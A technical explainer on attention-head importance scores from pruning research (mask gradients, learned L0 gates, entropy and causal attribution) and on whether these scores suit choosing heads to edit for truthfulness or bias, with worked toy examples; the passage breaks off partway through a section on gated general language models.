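# Using head-importance scores from pruning research to choose which attention heads to edit

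## Attention heads, head masks and what counts as a successful edit

An attention head is a small computing unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Heads move information between positions in a text. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and LLaMA-7B has 1,024. From about 2019 on, researchers who wanted smaller and faster models scored each head by how much worse the model's predictions got without it, then deleted the heads with low scores, a practice called pruning. Researchers have since used similar scores to choose which heads to edit to change a model's behavior, for instance to make its answers more truthful or less biased. It is far from obvious that a score built for pruning also works for choosing which heads to edit.

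### What a head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

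A layer has two parts: a row of attention heads, and a feed-forward network that handles each position on its own. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. To produce its output at position $i$, a head goes through three steps:

1. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a much shorter "value" vector $v_j$, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
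2. It computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector made from $x_i$ with a "key" vector made from $x_j$, and they add up to 1.
3. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions: $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

The vector $z$ is the head output. It is too short to go into the residual stream directly, so one more matrix, the output projection, maps it to the full width. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ at some position and $W_O^h$ for its projection, the whole row of heads does this:

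$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h W_O^h z_h$$

Textbooks usually write this step as stacking all the head outputs into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent, because splitting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum above. Editing a single head makes sense because each head has its own term in the sum, and one can change that term without changing the others. Even in newer models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, zeroing one head's output removes only that head's term, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out.

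This separation holds only within a layer, though. Later layers take the sum as input, so changing one head in layer 5 also changes what the heads in layer 6 compute.

### Head masks

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a number $\xi_h$, the head mask, in front of each term:

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h \xi_h W_O^h z_h$$

At $\xi_h = 1$ the head works as usual, and at $\xi_h = 0$ it is removed. Michel and colleagues used only those two values when they removed heads, but the formula is defined for any number and is differentiable with respect to $\xi_h$. Their mask multiplies the head's contribution after the projection, but multiplying $z_h$, the vector before the projection, gives the same result because $\xi_h (W_O^h z_h) = W_O^h (\xi_h z_h)$.

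To switch off one attention head in GPT-2, its output has to be zeroed before the attention block's output projection. The block concatenates the head outputs, multiplies them by the projection matrix and returns the result. Because the projection mixes the heads, zeroing the third slice of that result removes part of every head's contribution instead of switching off the third head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing piece of software and measured its effect. On a task where GPT-2 small should copy a word from earlier in the prompt, the faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated results across the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

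Even a correctly placed zero gives the network an activation that, as Huang notes, never occurs in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value and not from the loss of the head's work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an alternative called mean ablation, which replaces $z$ with its average over a dataset. This still removes whatever the head computes about the particular text, but it gives the later layers a more ordinary vector.

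The usual measure of damage is the loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a body of text. Pruning research used masks and this loss to score heads. The mask-gradient score is the average absolute derivative of $L$ with respect to $\xi_h$, taken at $\xi_h = 1$. L0 gates are multipliers learned under a penalty on the number of heads left on. Localized fine-tuning later added scaling factors, which are learned vectors that stretch or shrink each coordinate of $z$. Whatever the score, a selection rule then turns it into a set of heads, nearly always by ranking the heads and taking the top $K$. For editing, $K$ is typically a few per cent of all heads.

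### Five kinds of edit

Once the heads are settled, there are several things one can do to them. In the table, $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

| Edit | New head output | What the editor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | nothing |
| Rescaling | $c\,z_h$, or $(1 + A_h) \odot z_h$ | a number $c$, or a vector $A_h$ |
| Adding an offset | $z_h + \alpha v_h$ | a direction $v_h$ and a strength $\alpha$ |
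| Removing a subspace | $z_h - V_h^\top V_h z_h$ | a few perpendicular unit directions, the rows of $V_h$ |
| Training | $z_h + v_h$, where $v_h$ minimises a training loss | examples of the wanted behaviour |

Rescaling a head can mean amplifying it or using a negative multiplier, as well as turning it down. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment on a vision-language model in which a negative multiplier on colour-related heads removed colours from the model's image descriptions, and a large positive one filled the descriptions with colours.

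The best-known offset method is ITI, from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Its direction $v_h$ runs from the average head output on false answers to the average on true ones. The offset is the same at every token, so one can store the whole edit in the model's weights as a constant added in each layer. ITI keeps the chosen head's ordinary output and adds the offset to it, whereas zeroing removes that output without replacing it.

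Training the offsets is the most flexible option. In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) learn them by gradient descent from at most 500 examples. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) also let the offset's strength vary with the input. They replace $z_h$ with $z_h + \langle a, z \rangle b_h$, where $z$ stacks all the head outputs in the layer, $a$ and $b_h$ are learned vectors, and $b_h$ stays at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

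The choice of edit can make a large difference to the results. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compares zeroing whole heads with subspace removal, which removes from each chosen head the four directions along which its output changes most when a sentence swaps "he" and "she". With twenty heads edited in GPT-2, zeroing raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 71.35 to 96.31, while subspace removal raised it only to 75.59. Subspace removal also reduced the measured gap between the two pronouns slightly more, from 15.34 to 9.78, compared with 10.50 for zeroing. The two lists of twenty heads differed slightly but shared at least fifteen heads, so the difference in perplexity probably comes mostly from the edit. Comparing two selection rules therefore requires using the same edit for both.

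### Measuring success

Edit success is how much the target behaviour changes on held-out data, meaning examples not used to choose the heads or fit the edit. This figure is of little use without a measurement of side effects, which are changes in anything else, such as perplexity or accuracy on other tasks.

Li and colleagues, for example, tested ITI on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so the main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, ITI raised that product from 32.5% to 65.1%, but it also raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.56 to 2.92. Whether that trade is good depends on what the model is for, so Li and colleagues let the user choose the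 strength of the edit.

They also tried picking individual coordinates of head outputs instead of whole heads. On LLaMA-7B this was the worse edit, but selecting by truthfulness alone would have favored it, because it gave 55.3% truthful answers against 45.1% for the standard method. Its product of truth and informativeness was lower (39.2% against 42.3%), and its loss on web text was 4.01, compared with 2.41 for the standard method and 2.16 for the unedited model.

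Accuracy can hide side effects entirely. Before any edit, GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy could not fall. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where a head can lose much of its influence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer still changes in both cases, so it is the safer measure.

### Random-head controls

If an edit at 48 chosen heads makes a model more truthful, that is only weak evidence that the heads were well chosen, because the same edit might work just as well at any 48 heads. The random-head control checks this by applying the same edit to the same number of randomly drawn heads. The plain version draws from all heads in the model with equal probability, while the layer-matched version draws each random head from the same layer as the head it replaces. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026),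 a study of models that take both images and text, uses the layer-matched version and excludes the chosen heads from the draw.

Layer matching is useful because high-scoring heads often cluster in a few layers. If they beat the plain control but only tie with the layer-matched one, the score identifies a useful layer, but the ranking within that layer adds nothing. Huang's top five heads for copying, four of which are in the first two layers, beat both controls. Zeroing one of them lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for plain random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. None of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412.

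Huang could use 1,000 draws because each one only averages single-head effects that had already been measured. Most edits need a new run for every draw, but relying on a single draw can be misleading. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), which studies language models that process audio, five layer-matched draws of 29 heads in the same model produced steering accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650. With a spread that wide, a single random set could make almost any selection rule look very good or useless. The number of draws also limits the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/21 (just under 0.05) with 20 draws and 0.004 with 250.

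### Three things a score may measure

The formulas above don't rule out the following two hypothetical heads. The first copies names from earlier in the text. Zeroing it raises the loss on almost everything, but adding an offset meant to make the model truthful makes the answers incoherent before they get any truer. The second head does so little that zeroing it leaves the loss unchanged, yet the later layers are very sensitive to one direction in its output, and a small offset along that direction changes which answers the model gives. A pruning score would rank the first head above the second, which is the wrong order for editing truthfulness.

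The word "importance" covers at least three quantities that can come apart in this way:

- Need for the general loss: how much $L$ on ordinary text rises when $\xi_h$ goes from 1 to 0.
- Need for a task's loss: the same rise, with $L$ computed only on examples of one task.
- Leverage over a behaviour: how far an edit at the head can move that behaviour while the side effects stay tolerable.

Need for the general loss and need for a task's loss differ only in the data used to measure them, and they are hard to distinguish in practice. Huang tested whether the five copying heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. They mattered more for copying by 0.139 in log-probability, but random sets of heads often showed a similar margin (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the margin shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). So those heads may be useful for everything. Unlike need, leverage is defined only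 for a particular edit, so a head could have a lot of leverage under a trained offset and none under zeroing.

The main alternative to loss-based selection is ITI's own rule. For every head, Li and colleagues train a probe, a linear classifier that takes $z$ at the last token of a question-and-answer pair and predicts whether the answer is true. They keep the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data. In LLaMA-7B they kept 48 heads, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. Probe accuracy involves no mask or next-token loss, and it measures none of the three quantities in the list. High accuracy means that the head's output contains information about whether an answer is true, but the later layers may not use that information.

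## The gradient of the loss with respect to a head mask

The most direct way to measure how much a model depends on a head is to set the head's mask to 0 and see how far the loss rises. For a model with hundreds of heads, that means hundreds of runs over the data. To reduce this computation, Michel and colleagues measured how steeply the loss changes when a mask moves slightly away from 1. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this slope for every head in one forward and backward pass.

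### Deriving the score

Take one example $x$ and one head, with output $z_t$ at position $t$. Moving the mask from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$ changes the output by $\varepsilon z_t$ at every position. By the chain rule, a small change in $z_t$ changes the loss by the dot product of that change with the gradient $\partial L / \partial z_t$. Adding up the positions and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi}\right|_{\xi = 1} = \sum_t z_t \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}$$

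If $z$ stands for the outputs at all positions stacked into one long vector, the right-hand side is simply $z \cdot \partial L / \partial z$. The mask-gradient score of head $h$ is the average size of this number over many examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| z_h \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial z_h} \right|$$

A head scores high only if its output is large and the loss changes steeply along the direction of that output. A head whose output is orthogonal to the gradient scores zero, even if changing the output in another direction would greatly change the loss. The derivation does not require $L$ to be the next-token loss, and later work on social bias uses a measure of bias instead.

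To be useful for pruning, the slope at $\xi = 1$ has to predict the loss at $\xi = 0$. Write $L(\xi)$ for the loss on one example as a function of one mask. Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(0) = L(1) - L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(c)$$

for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Without the last term, the change in loss from removing the head is $L(0) - L(1) \approx -L'(1)$. A derivative of −0.3, for example, predicts that removing the head raises the loss by 0.3.

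Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had already derived this estimate for image networks, where the units to remove are feature maps instead of attention heads. Michel and colleagues describe their score as equivalent to this one. Molchanov and colleagues dropped the second-order term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected the activation function in their networks to keep it small.

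Going from 1 to 0 is a large step, though, and the dropped term can account for the whole effect. Suppose $L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - \xi)$. At $\xi = 1$ the loss is flat, so the gradient is zero, but removing the head raises the loss to 0.5. Similarly, whenever a model already gives the right word a probability close to 1, the loss is nearly flat and all heads get small gradients on that example, including the ones that supplied the answer.

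### Why the score uses absolute values

If the derivative is +0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another, the average is 0, which would make the head look irrelevant, but the average absolute value is 0.4. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason. It has to be applied to each example separately, because averaging the loss over a batch first would let the two derivatives cancel. Contributions from different positions within one example can still cancel, since the sum over $t$ is inside the absolute value.

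This cancellation is normal in a well-trained model. Changing $\xi$ rescales the head's output projection, which training has already adjusted. At a minimum of the training loss, the average derivative with respect to every weight is zero, so the average derivative with respect to $\xi$ is zero for every head too. The signed average over the training data therefore doesn't distinguish important heads from useless ones. The actual average increase in loss from removing a head comes from the second-order term, which the estimate leaves out.

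Taking the absolute value recovers the spread of the derivatives. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, as Molchanov and colleagues point out. So $I_h$ estimates how much the loss moves, up or down, on a typical example without the head, and it is a bit misleading to call it an estimate of how much the loss rises.

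Some evidence suggests that this is the better quantity for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each feature map from an image network, then pruned in two orders. The network kept more accuracy when they first removed the maps whose absence changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they first removed the maps whose absence lowered the loss most. Each removal that lowered the loss appeared to be an improvement, but it was also a large change to the network, and these changes accumulated badly.

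The sign of the derivative may still be worth keeping for editing, because someone who plans to rescale heads needs to know whether to scale each one up or down, and $I_h$ alone doesn't provide that. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, keeps both the sign and the size. It treats a head with a negative derivative as supportive, since increasing the head's output lowers the loss, and a head with a positive derivative as potentially harmful.

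### What normalising by layer does to the ranking

Following Molchanov and colleagues, Michel and colleagues also divide each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This can change how heads from different layers rank against each other, but not the order within a layer.

Suppose two layers have two heads each, with raw scores of 3 and 4 in the first and 0.3 and 0.4 in the second. Pruning half the heads by raw score removes the entire second layer. After normalisation, both layers have scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so pruning removes the weaker head from each. The normalised score measures a head's importance relative to the other heads in its layer. In a layer of 16 equally important heads, each gets 0.25, however large or small their raw scores are.

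Normalising the scores helped a lot in image networks. Molchanov and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the gradient score and the measured effect of removing a feature map. Across all layers of VGG-16, an image classifier they had fine-tuned to recognise bird species, normalising raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.73. In AlexNet, an older classifier, on the general ImageNet photo collection, it rose from 0.11 to 0.55. Because these figures are for feature maps, they don't settle whether normalising is right for choosing heads to edit. But two people who both pick "the top 48 heads by gradient" can end up with quite different lists if only one of them normalises.

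### The 2019 pruning experiments

Michel and colleagues studied two models that were standard at the time. One translated English into French and had 288 heads, 96 of them in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The other was BERT, a 144-head model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first tests the effect of removing each head on its own. In the encoder, only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, and half of those 8 improved it. The full model scored 36.05, and no single removal in the encoder changed the score by more than 0.53. Most layers could even be reduced to a single head with little damage. The clear exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only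 the best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" next reports the effect of removing heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. Removing about 20% of the heads in the translation model or 40% in BERT caused no noticeable loss in performance, but performance fell sharply beyond that. On a sentiment task, BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads.

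Pruning in order of $I_h$ also worked better than pruning in order of the measured single-head effects, even though the gradient is meant to be a substitute for measuring removal that takes less compute. Noise in the measurements probably explains part of the difference. If only 8 of 96 removals have a detectable effect on BLEU, the order of the other 88 is largely chance. The gradient score comes from the loss, which is sensitive to much smaller changes.

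Michel and colleagues then checked whether the same heads mattered on other data. For each model, the effects of removing individual heads on two datasets correlated above 0.5, and they concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. "Universally" is too strong, since both datasets in each pair tested the same task on different kinds of text. The result shows that a head's importance carries over between domains, but not that it carries over between behaviours.

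Later work extended the finding to a much larger model. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, a 2022 study of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, computed importance scores in OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters, both for single tasks and for many tasks together. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), the study found that removing up to 70% of the model's heads caused minimal decline, and that certain heads mattered regardless of the task. This is better evidence that some heads are generally useful than results from two test sets for one task.

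### Two heads that cover for each other

In the encoder, 88 of 96 heads were individually dispensable as far as the BLEU test could tell, yet only about a fifth of the whole translation model's heads could go together. A toy example with two heads shows how this can happen. Let the loss be

$$L = \max(0,\ 1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2)$$

so that either head alone is enough to keep the loss at zero. With both masks at 1, the expression inside the maximum is −1, the loss is 0, and small changes to either mask make no difference. Both gradients are therefore zero. Removing the first head gives $\max(0, 1 - 0 - 1) = 0$, and removing the second gives the same. But removing both gives a loss of 1.

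So the gradient score and the exact single-head measurement both give each head a low importance, even though the pair matters. More data or a better approximation of single removals wouldn't help, because the importance of a set of heads is not the sum of its members' individual importances. *OrthoReg* (2020) makes this objection to pruning methods for image networks, which add up the scores of individual filters as if they were independent, although filters in the same layer are often highly correlated.

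The danger in pruning is deleting both heads. Anyone who instead picks the top $K$ heads by gradient for editing will skip this pair, even though editing both heads at once would control the outcome.

### Recomputing the score after each removal

One remedy is to remove a single head and recompute all the scores before choosing the next. If the toy loss is changed slightly to $\max(0,\ 1.1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2)$, both gradients still start at zero. After the first head is removed, the loss is 0.1 and the gradient for the second head is −1, so the second head is kept under the new ranking.

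Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, built a pruning method on this idea because scores become outdated as heads are removed. They show that removing one head from BERT changes the gradients elsewhere, including in other layers. Unlike the mask gradient, their score uses the size of the model's output instead of the loss. They take the gradient of that size with respect to each head's query, key and value weights, then multiply the lengths of the three gradients together.

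On a financial sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08% with only about 20% of its heads left. This was better than removing heads at random or ranking them by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. But Guo and Sheridan did not compare against their own score computed only once, or against the mask gradient, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recomputing. Recomputing also takes much more computation, because every head removed requires a new round of backward passes. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reduces this computation by recomputing its gradients once per layer instead of after every removal.

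The product of three gradients can be close to zero even for a useful head. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its query and key weights have almost no effect, so those two gradients are close to zero, and so is the product.

### Adding attention entropy

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, aimed to protect such heads. They noticed that BERT's accuracy drops sharply once gradient-based pruning passes a certain point. Some of the heads removed around that point attended strongly to the words that decide a sentence's sentiment, while some of the remaining heads attended to uninformative words.

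Their score, HIES, combines the mask gradient with attention entropy. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low for concentrated attention and high for diffuse attention. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1 (the hats below), they compute

$$\text{HIES}_h = \alpha\, \hat{I}_h + (1 - \alpha)(1 - \hat{H}_h)$$

where $H_h$ is the head's average entropy and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Heads with a small gradient and diffuse attention go first. The table gives BERT's average score over eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, where the unpruned model gets 86.80.

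| Heads removed | Random order | Mask gradient | HIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

At 50% pruning, the older score is almost ten points ahead of random removal, and entropy adds about two more. Choi and colleagues report gains of up to 15.2% in quality and 2.04 times in stability, which they measure against the unpruned model. Both figures match the results at 50% pruning on a single task, CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. Quality on that task rose from 59.48 to 68.52 and stability from 40.84 to 83.13.

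Even the two-point average gain probably comes partly from tuning, because Choi and colleagues tune $\alpha$ separately for each task and pruning level, and a value near 1 gives back the plain gradient ranking. Their entropy-only baseline doesn't isolate the effect of entropy either, because it removes the most concentrated heads first, the opposite of what HIES does.

It is also unclear why entropy should help. Later layers receive only the head's output, so if two heads made identical contributions to the residual stream, removing either would do the same damage, whatever their attention patterns. If entropy improves the ranking, it probably does so by compensating for errors in the first-order estimate.

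### Measuring the damage directly

The last option is to measure the effect of removing each head directly instead of estimating it from the gradient. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that gradients are too local to guarantee either that removing a head with a large gradient does harm or that a head with a small one is redundant. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning, zeroes one head at a time and records the rise in loss on 384 to 768 reasoning problems. Because a few problems can produce huge spikes in the loss, they split the set into three or five parts and take the median.

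After scoring the heads, the method converts each head's score into a factor between 1 and 10 and multiplies the size of every weight in the head by that factor. It then deletes the weights with the smallest scaled sizes across the model, rather than whole heads. Weights in the feed-forward networks get the average factor of the heads in their layer, which is a rough guess.

The main comparison is with Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input. With 20% of the weights removed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.8% of ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% under Wanda and 81.1% before pruning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 65.4%, compared with 72.1% under Wanda. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods were within about 1.5 points of each other whether 10% or 20% of the weights were removed.

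The accuracies look rather noisy. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scored 59.5% on GSM8K with 10% of its weights removed and 72.1% with 20% removed, and it is hard to see why removing more weights should help that much. With 50% removed, the new method broke down on Llama-3, reaching a perplexity of 428.2, compared with 55.6 for Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to the rough treatment of the feed-forward weights.

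Causal Attribution Pruning did not include a gradient-based head score among its baselines, so its experiment doesn't show that measuring the effect of removing a head ranks heads better than estimating it. The only direct comparison above, from 2019, favoured the gradient, though it measured the effect of removal in BLEU and accuracy instead of loss. Masking heads one at a time also doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the two-head example, Causal Attribution Pruning would give both heads a score of zero.

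When Sheth and colleagues scored heads on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems, perplexity after pruning was similar, but accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge tended to be lower. They report this only as a tendency from development runs and give no figures.

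## Learned gates with a penalty on the number of heads kept

Scores computed for one head at a time miss pairs in which either head can compensate when the other is removed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, avoided this problem by giving each head in a translation model its own multiplier, called a gate, and training all the gates together to keep the loss low with as few heads as possible. The gate $g_h$ multiplies the head output, as the mask $\xi_h$ did, and does not depend on the input sentence.

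### Why a count of open gates has no useful gradient

The natural objective is the loss plus a penalty for each non-zero gate. Gradient descent can't reduce the number of non-zero gates, known as the L0 norm. Moving a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change the count, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at 0, where the count jumps. Trying every combination is also impractical, since 48 heads have $2^{48}$ on-off settings, about 280 trillion.

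Unlike a penalty on the number of heads kept, a penalty on the sum of the gates (an L1 penalty) has a gradient, but it also shrinks the gates of useful heads. The count penalty is the same for a gate at 0.1 as for a gate at 1, so lowering a useful head's gate without closing it doesn't reduce the penalty.

With random gates, head $h$ is on with probability $\pi_h$, and the expected number of heads kept is the sum of the $\pi_h$, which is smooth. But the loss still depends on whether each gate is sampled as on or off, and backpropagation can't pass through that sampling to $\pi_h$. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this problem in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* with a distribution they named the Hard Concrete. They used it to prune neurons and feature maps, and Voita and colleagues applied it to heads.

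### Sample, stretch, clip

Each gate has one trained number, $\phi$. For every training batch, the gate gets a new random value in three steps:

1. Sample: draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $s = \text{sigmoid}\big((\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \phi)/\beta\big)$. A larger $\phi$ moves $s$ towards 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the draws gather near the two ends.
2. Stretch: compute $\bar{s} = (1 + 2\epsilon)s - \epsilon$, which runs from just below 0 to just above 1.
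3. Clip: set $g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$.

Without the stretch, $s$ would get close to 0 but never reach it, so no head would be fully off. Clipping sets everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. Once $u$ is fixed, the gate is an ordinary function of $\phi$, so backpropagation works. The gradient is zero on clipped draws, but draws that fall between 0 and 1 still provide a gradient.

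The probability that the gate is open has a simple formula:

$$P(g > 0) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\phi - \beta \log\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right)$$

Louizos and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$, which makes $\beta\log(0.1/1.1)$ about −1.6. At $\phi = 0$, the gate is then open with probability sigmoid(1.6), or 0.83. It is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between the two in the remaining 66%. A draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$, which stretches to −0.057 and clips to 0. A draw of $u = 0.3$ gives a gate of 0.16. If training lowers $\phi$ to −4, the probability of an open gate drops to 0.08.

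### The objective and the price of a head

The full objective adds up these probabilities and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$:

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h > 0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_{\text{xent}}$ for the usual translation loss. The gate in the example above would add $0.83\lambda$ to the objective. Keeping a head open lowers the objective only if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$.

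Voita and colleagues found that nearly every gate ended up almost certainly closed or open, although nothing in the objective explicitly rewards fully open gates. They attribute this to the noise, which discourages intermediate values. After training, one can delete the closed heads and remove all the gates.

This is convenient for pruning but awkward for a selection rule that takes the top $K$. The heads that the method keeps all have gates close to 1, so there is little to rank them by. Raising $\lambda$ and noting which heads drop out first gives a rough order, but the number of heads kept can change abruptly. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, put the same gates on 64 heads of a model that summarises news articles. They removed 2 heads with $\lambda = 1$ and 34 with $\lambda = 3$.

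Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, had the same trouble hitting a target number of heads with Voita's method. To compare it with other methods at the same number of heads, they had to put back the discarded heads with the highest gate values or drop the kept heads with the lowest. Their own method takes $K$ as an input. It learns a score for each head, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the $K$ highest, using a smoothed version of this selection so that gradients can flow. This would be easier to use for someone who wants exactly 48 heads to edit.

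### Which heads survived in translation

Voita and colleagues worked mainly on English-to-Russian translation, using a model with 48 encoder heads. On WMT, a standard collection of translated text, removing 38 of the heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

Before pruning, the researchers had sorted the heads by what each one attends to. A positional head puts its largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than always guessing the most common distance between them would. Pruning removed these two kinds of head last. On the subtitles, an encoder with 17 heads left still had heads for every role the researchers had identified.

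They also ran the method with gates on all 144 heads, including the decoder's. Keeping 58 of them lowered BLEU on WMT from 29.6 to 29.36. The method pruned encoder heads first and the decoder heads that attend to the source sentence last. This order is consistent with the large drop Michel and colleagues saw when they pruned most of those decoder heads in the last layer.

However, pruning can still remove a head with a recognisable role. In the summarisation model, it kept all the positional heads, which made up almost half of the remaining heads, but removed one that attends to place names, although that sounds useful for summarising news. Removing 34 heads only lowered the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, from 38.76 to 38.67.

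### A closed gate after retraining

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and trained the encoder's weights together with the gates. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of the removed encoder heads. Within the encoder, functions still shifted between heads. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

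So a closed gate means that the model can do without the head once the rest of the encoder has adapted, but zeroing that head in the original model could still do harm. A surviving head, in turn, may have been kept because of a function it acquired during pruning. Methods that edit the original model, such as ITI, work on heads that never went through this process.

The adaptation seems to matter a lot. Michel and colleagues pruned a translation model without retraining and could remove only about 20% of its heads before quality fell noticeably, whereas Voita and colleagues removed 60% with a loss of 0.24 BLEU. The comparison is rough because the models and language pairs differ. Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran both methods on the same two tasks and also found that pruning during training works better than pruning afterwards. Still, one method learns its scores and the other computes them from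 a gradient, so retraining may not explain the entire gap.

### Which of two interchangeable heads stays

The gates handle the pair of redundant heads from the previous section, where either head alone keeps the loss at zero, better than the gradient does. With a price of $\lambda$ per open head, the objective becomes

$$\max(0,\ 1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of open heads})$$

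The total is $2\lambda$ with both heads open, $\lambda$ with one open, and 1 with none. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the total is lowest with exactly one head open.

Nothing in the objective decides which head to keep, since the total is $\lambda$ either way. To see how training settles it, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the gates are open, and assume for simplicity that each gate is either 0 or 1. The loss is 1 only when both are closed, so the expected total is

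$$C = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) + \lambda(p_1 + p_2), \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial p_1} = \lambda - (1 - p_2)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$ and both probabilities are 0.7, so both derivatives are zero. If noise raises $p_2$ to 0.71, the derivative for $p_1$ becomes positive and training starts to lower $p_1$. This pushes $p_2$ up further, until the second head is always on and the first is always off. If noise had raised $p_1$ instead, training would have kept the first head.

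When two heads do the same job and the gates keep only one, the removed head may be just as good a place to edit, but the list from a single run omits it. Zeroing only the kept head is a poor choice, because the other head is still on in the original model and compensates.

The summarisation model shows signs of this redundancy. Before pruning, Baan and colleagues removed each head on its own and found no significant change in ROUGE-1, except for one head that the model uses to copy words from the article. After pruning, removing any one of six remaining heads caused a significant drop, probably because those six had backups before. Some of the change could also come from retraining, if the six heads took on extra work.

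### Gates on general language models

Training the gates on a frozen model avoids the adaptation problem. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) put L0 gates on GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, two general language models that can translate when given an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. They describe training only the gates, so the models' weights presumably stayed fixed. They initialized the gates at 1 and trained them on 10,000 English–French sentence pairs.

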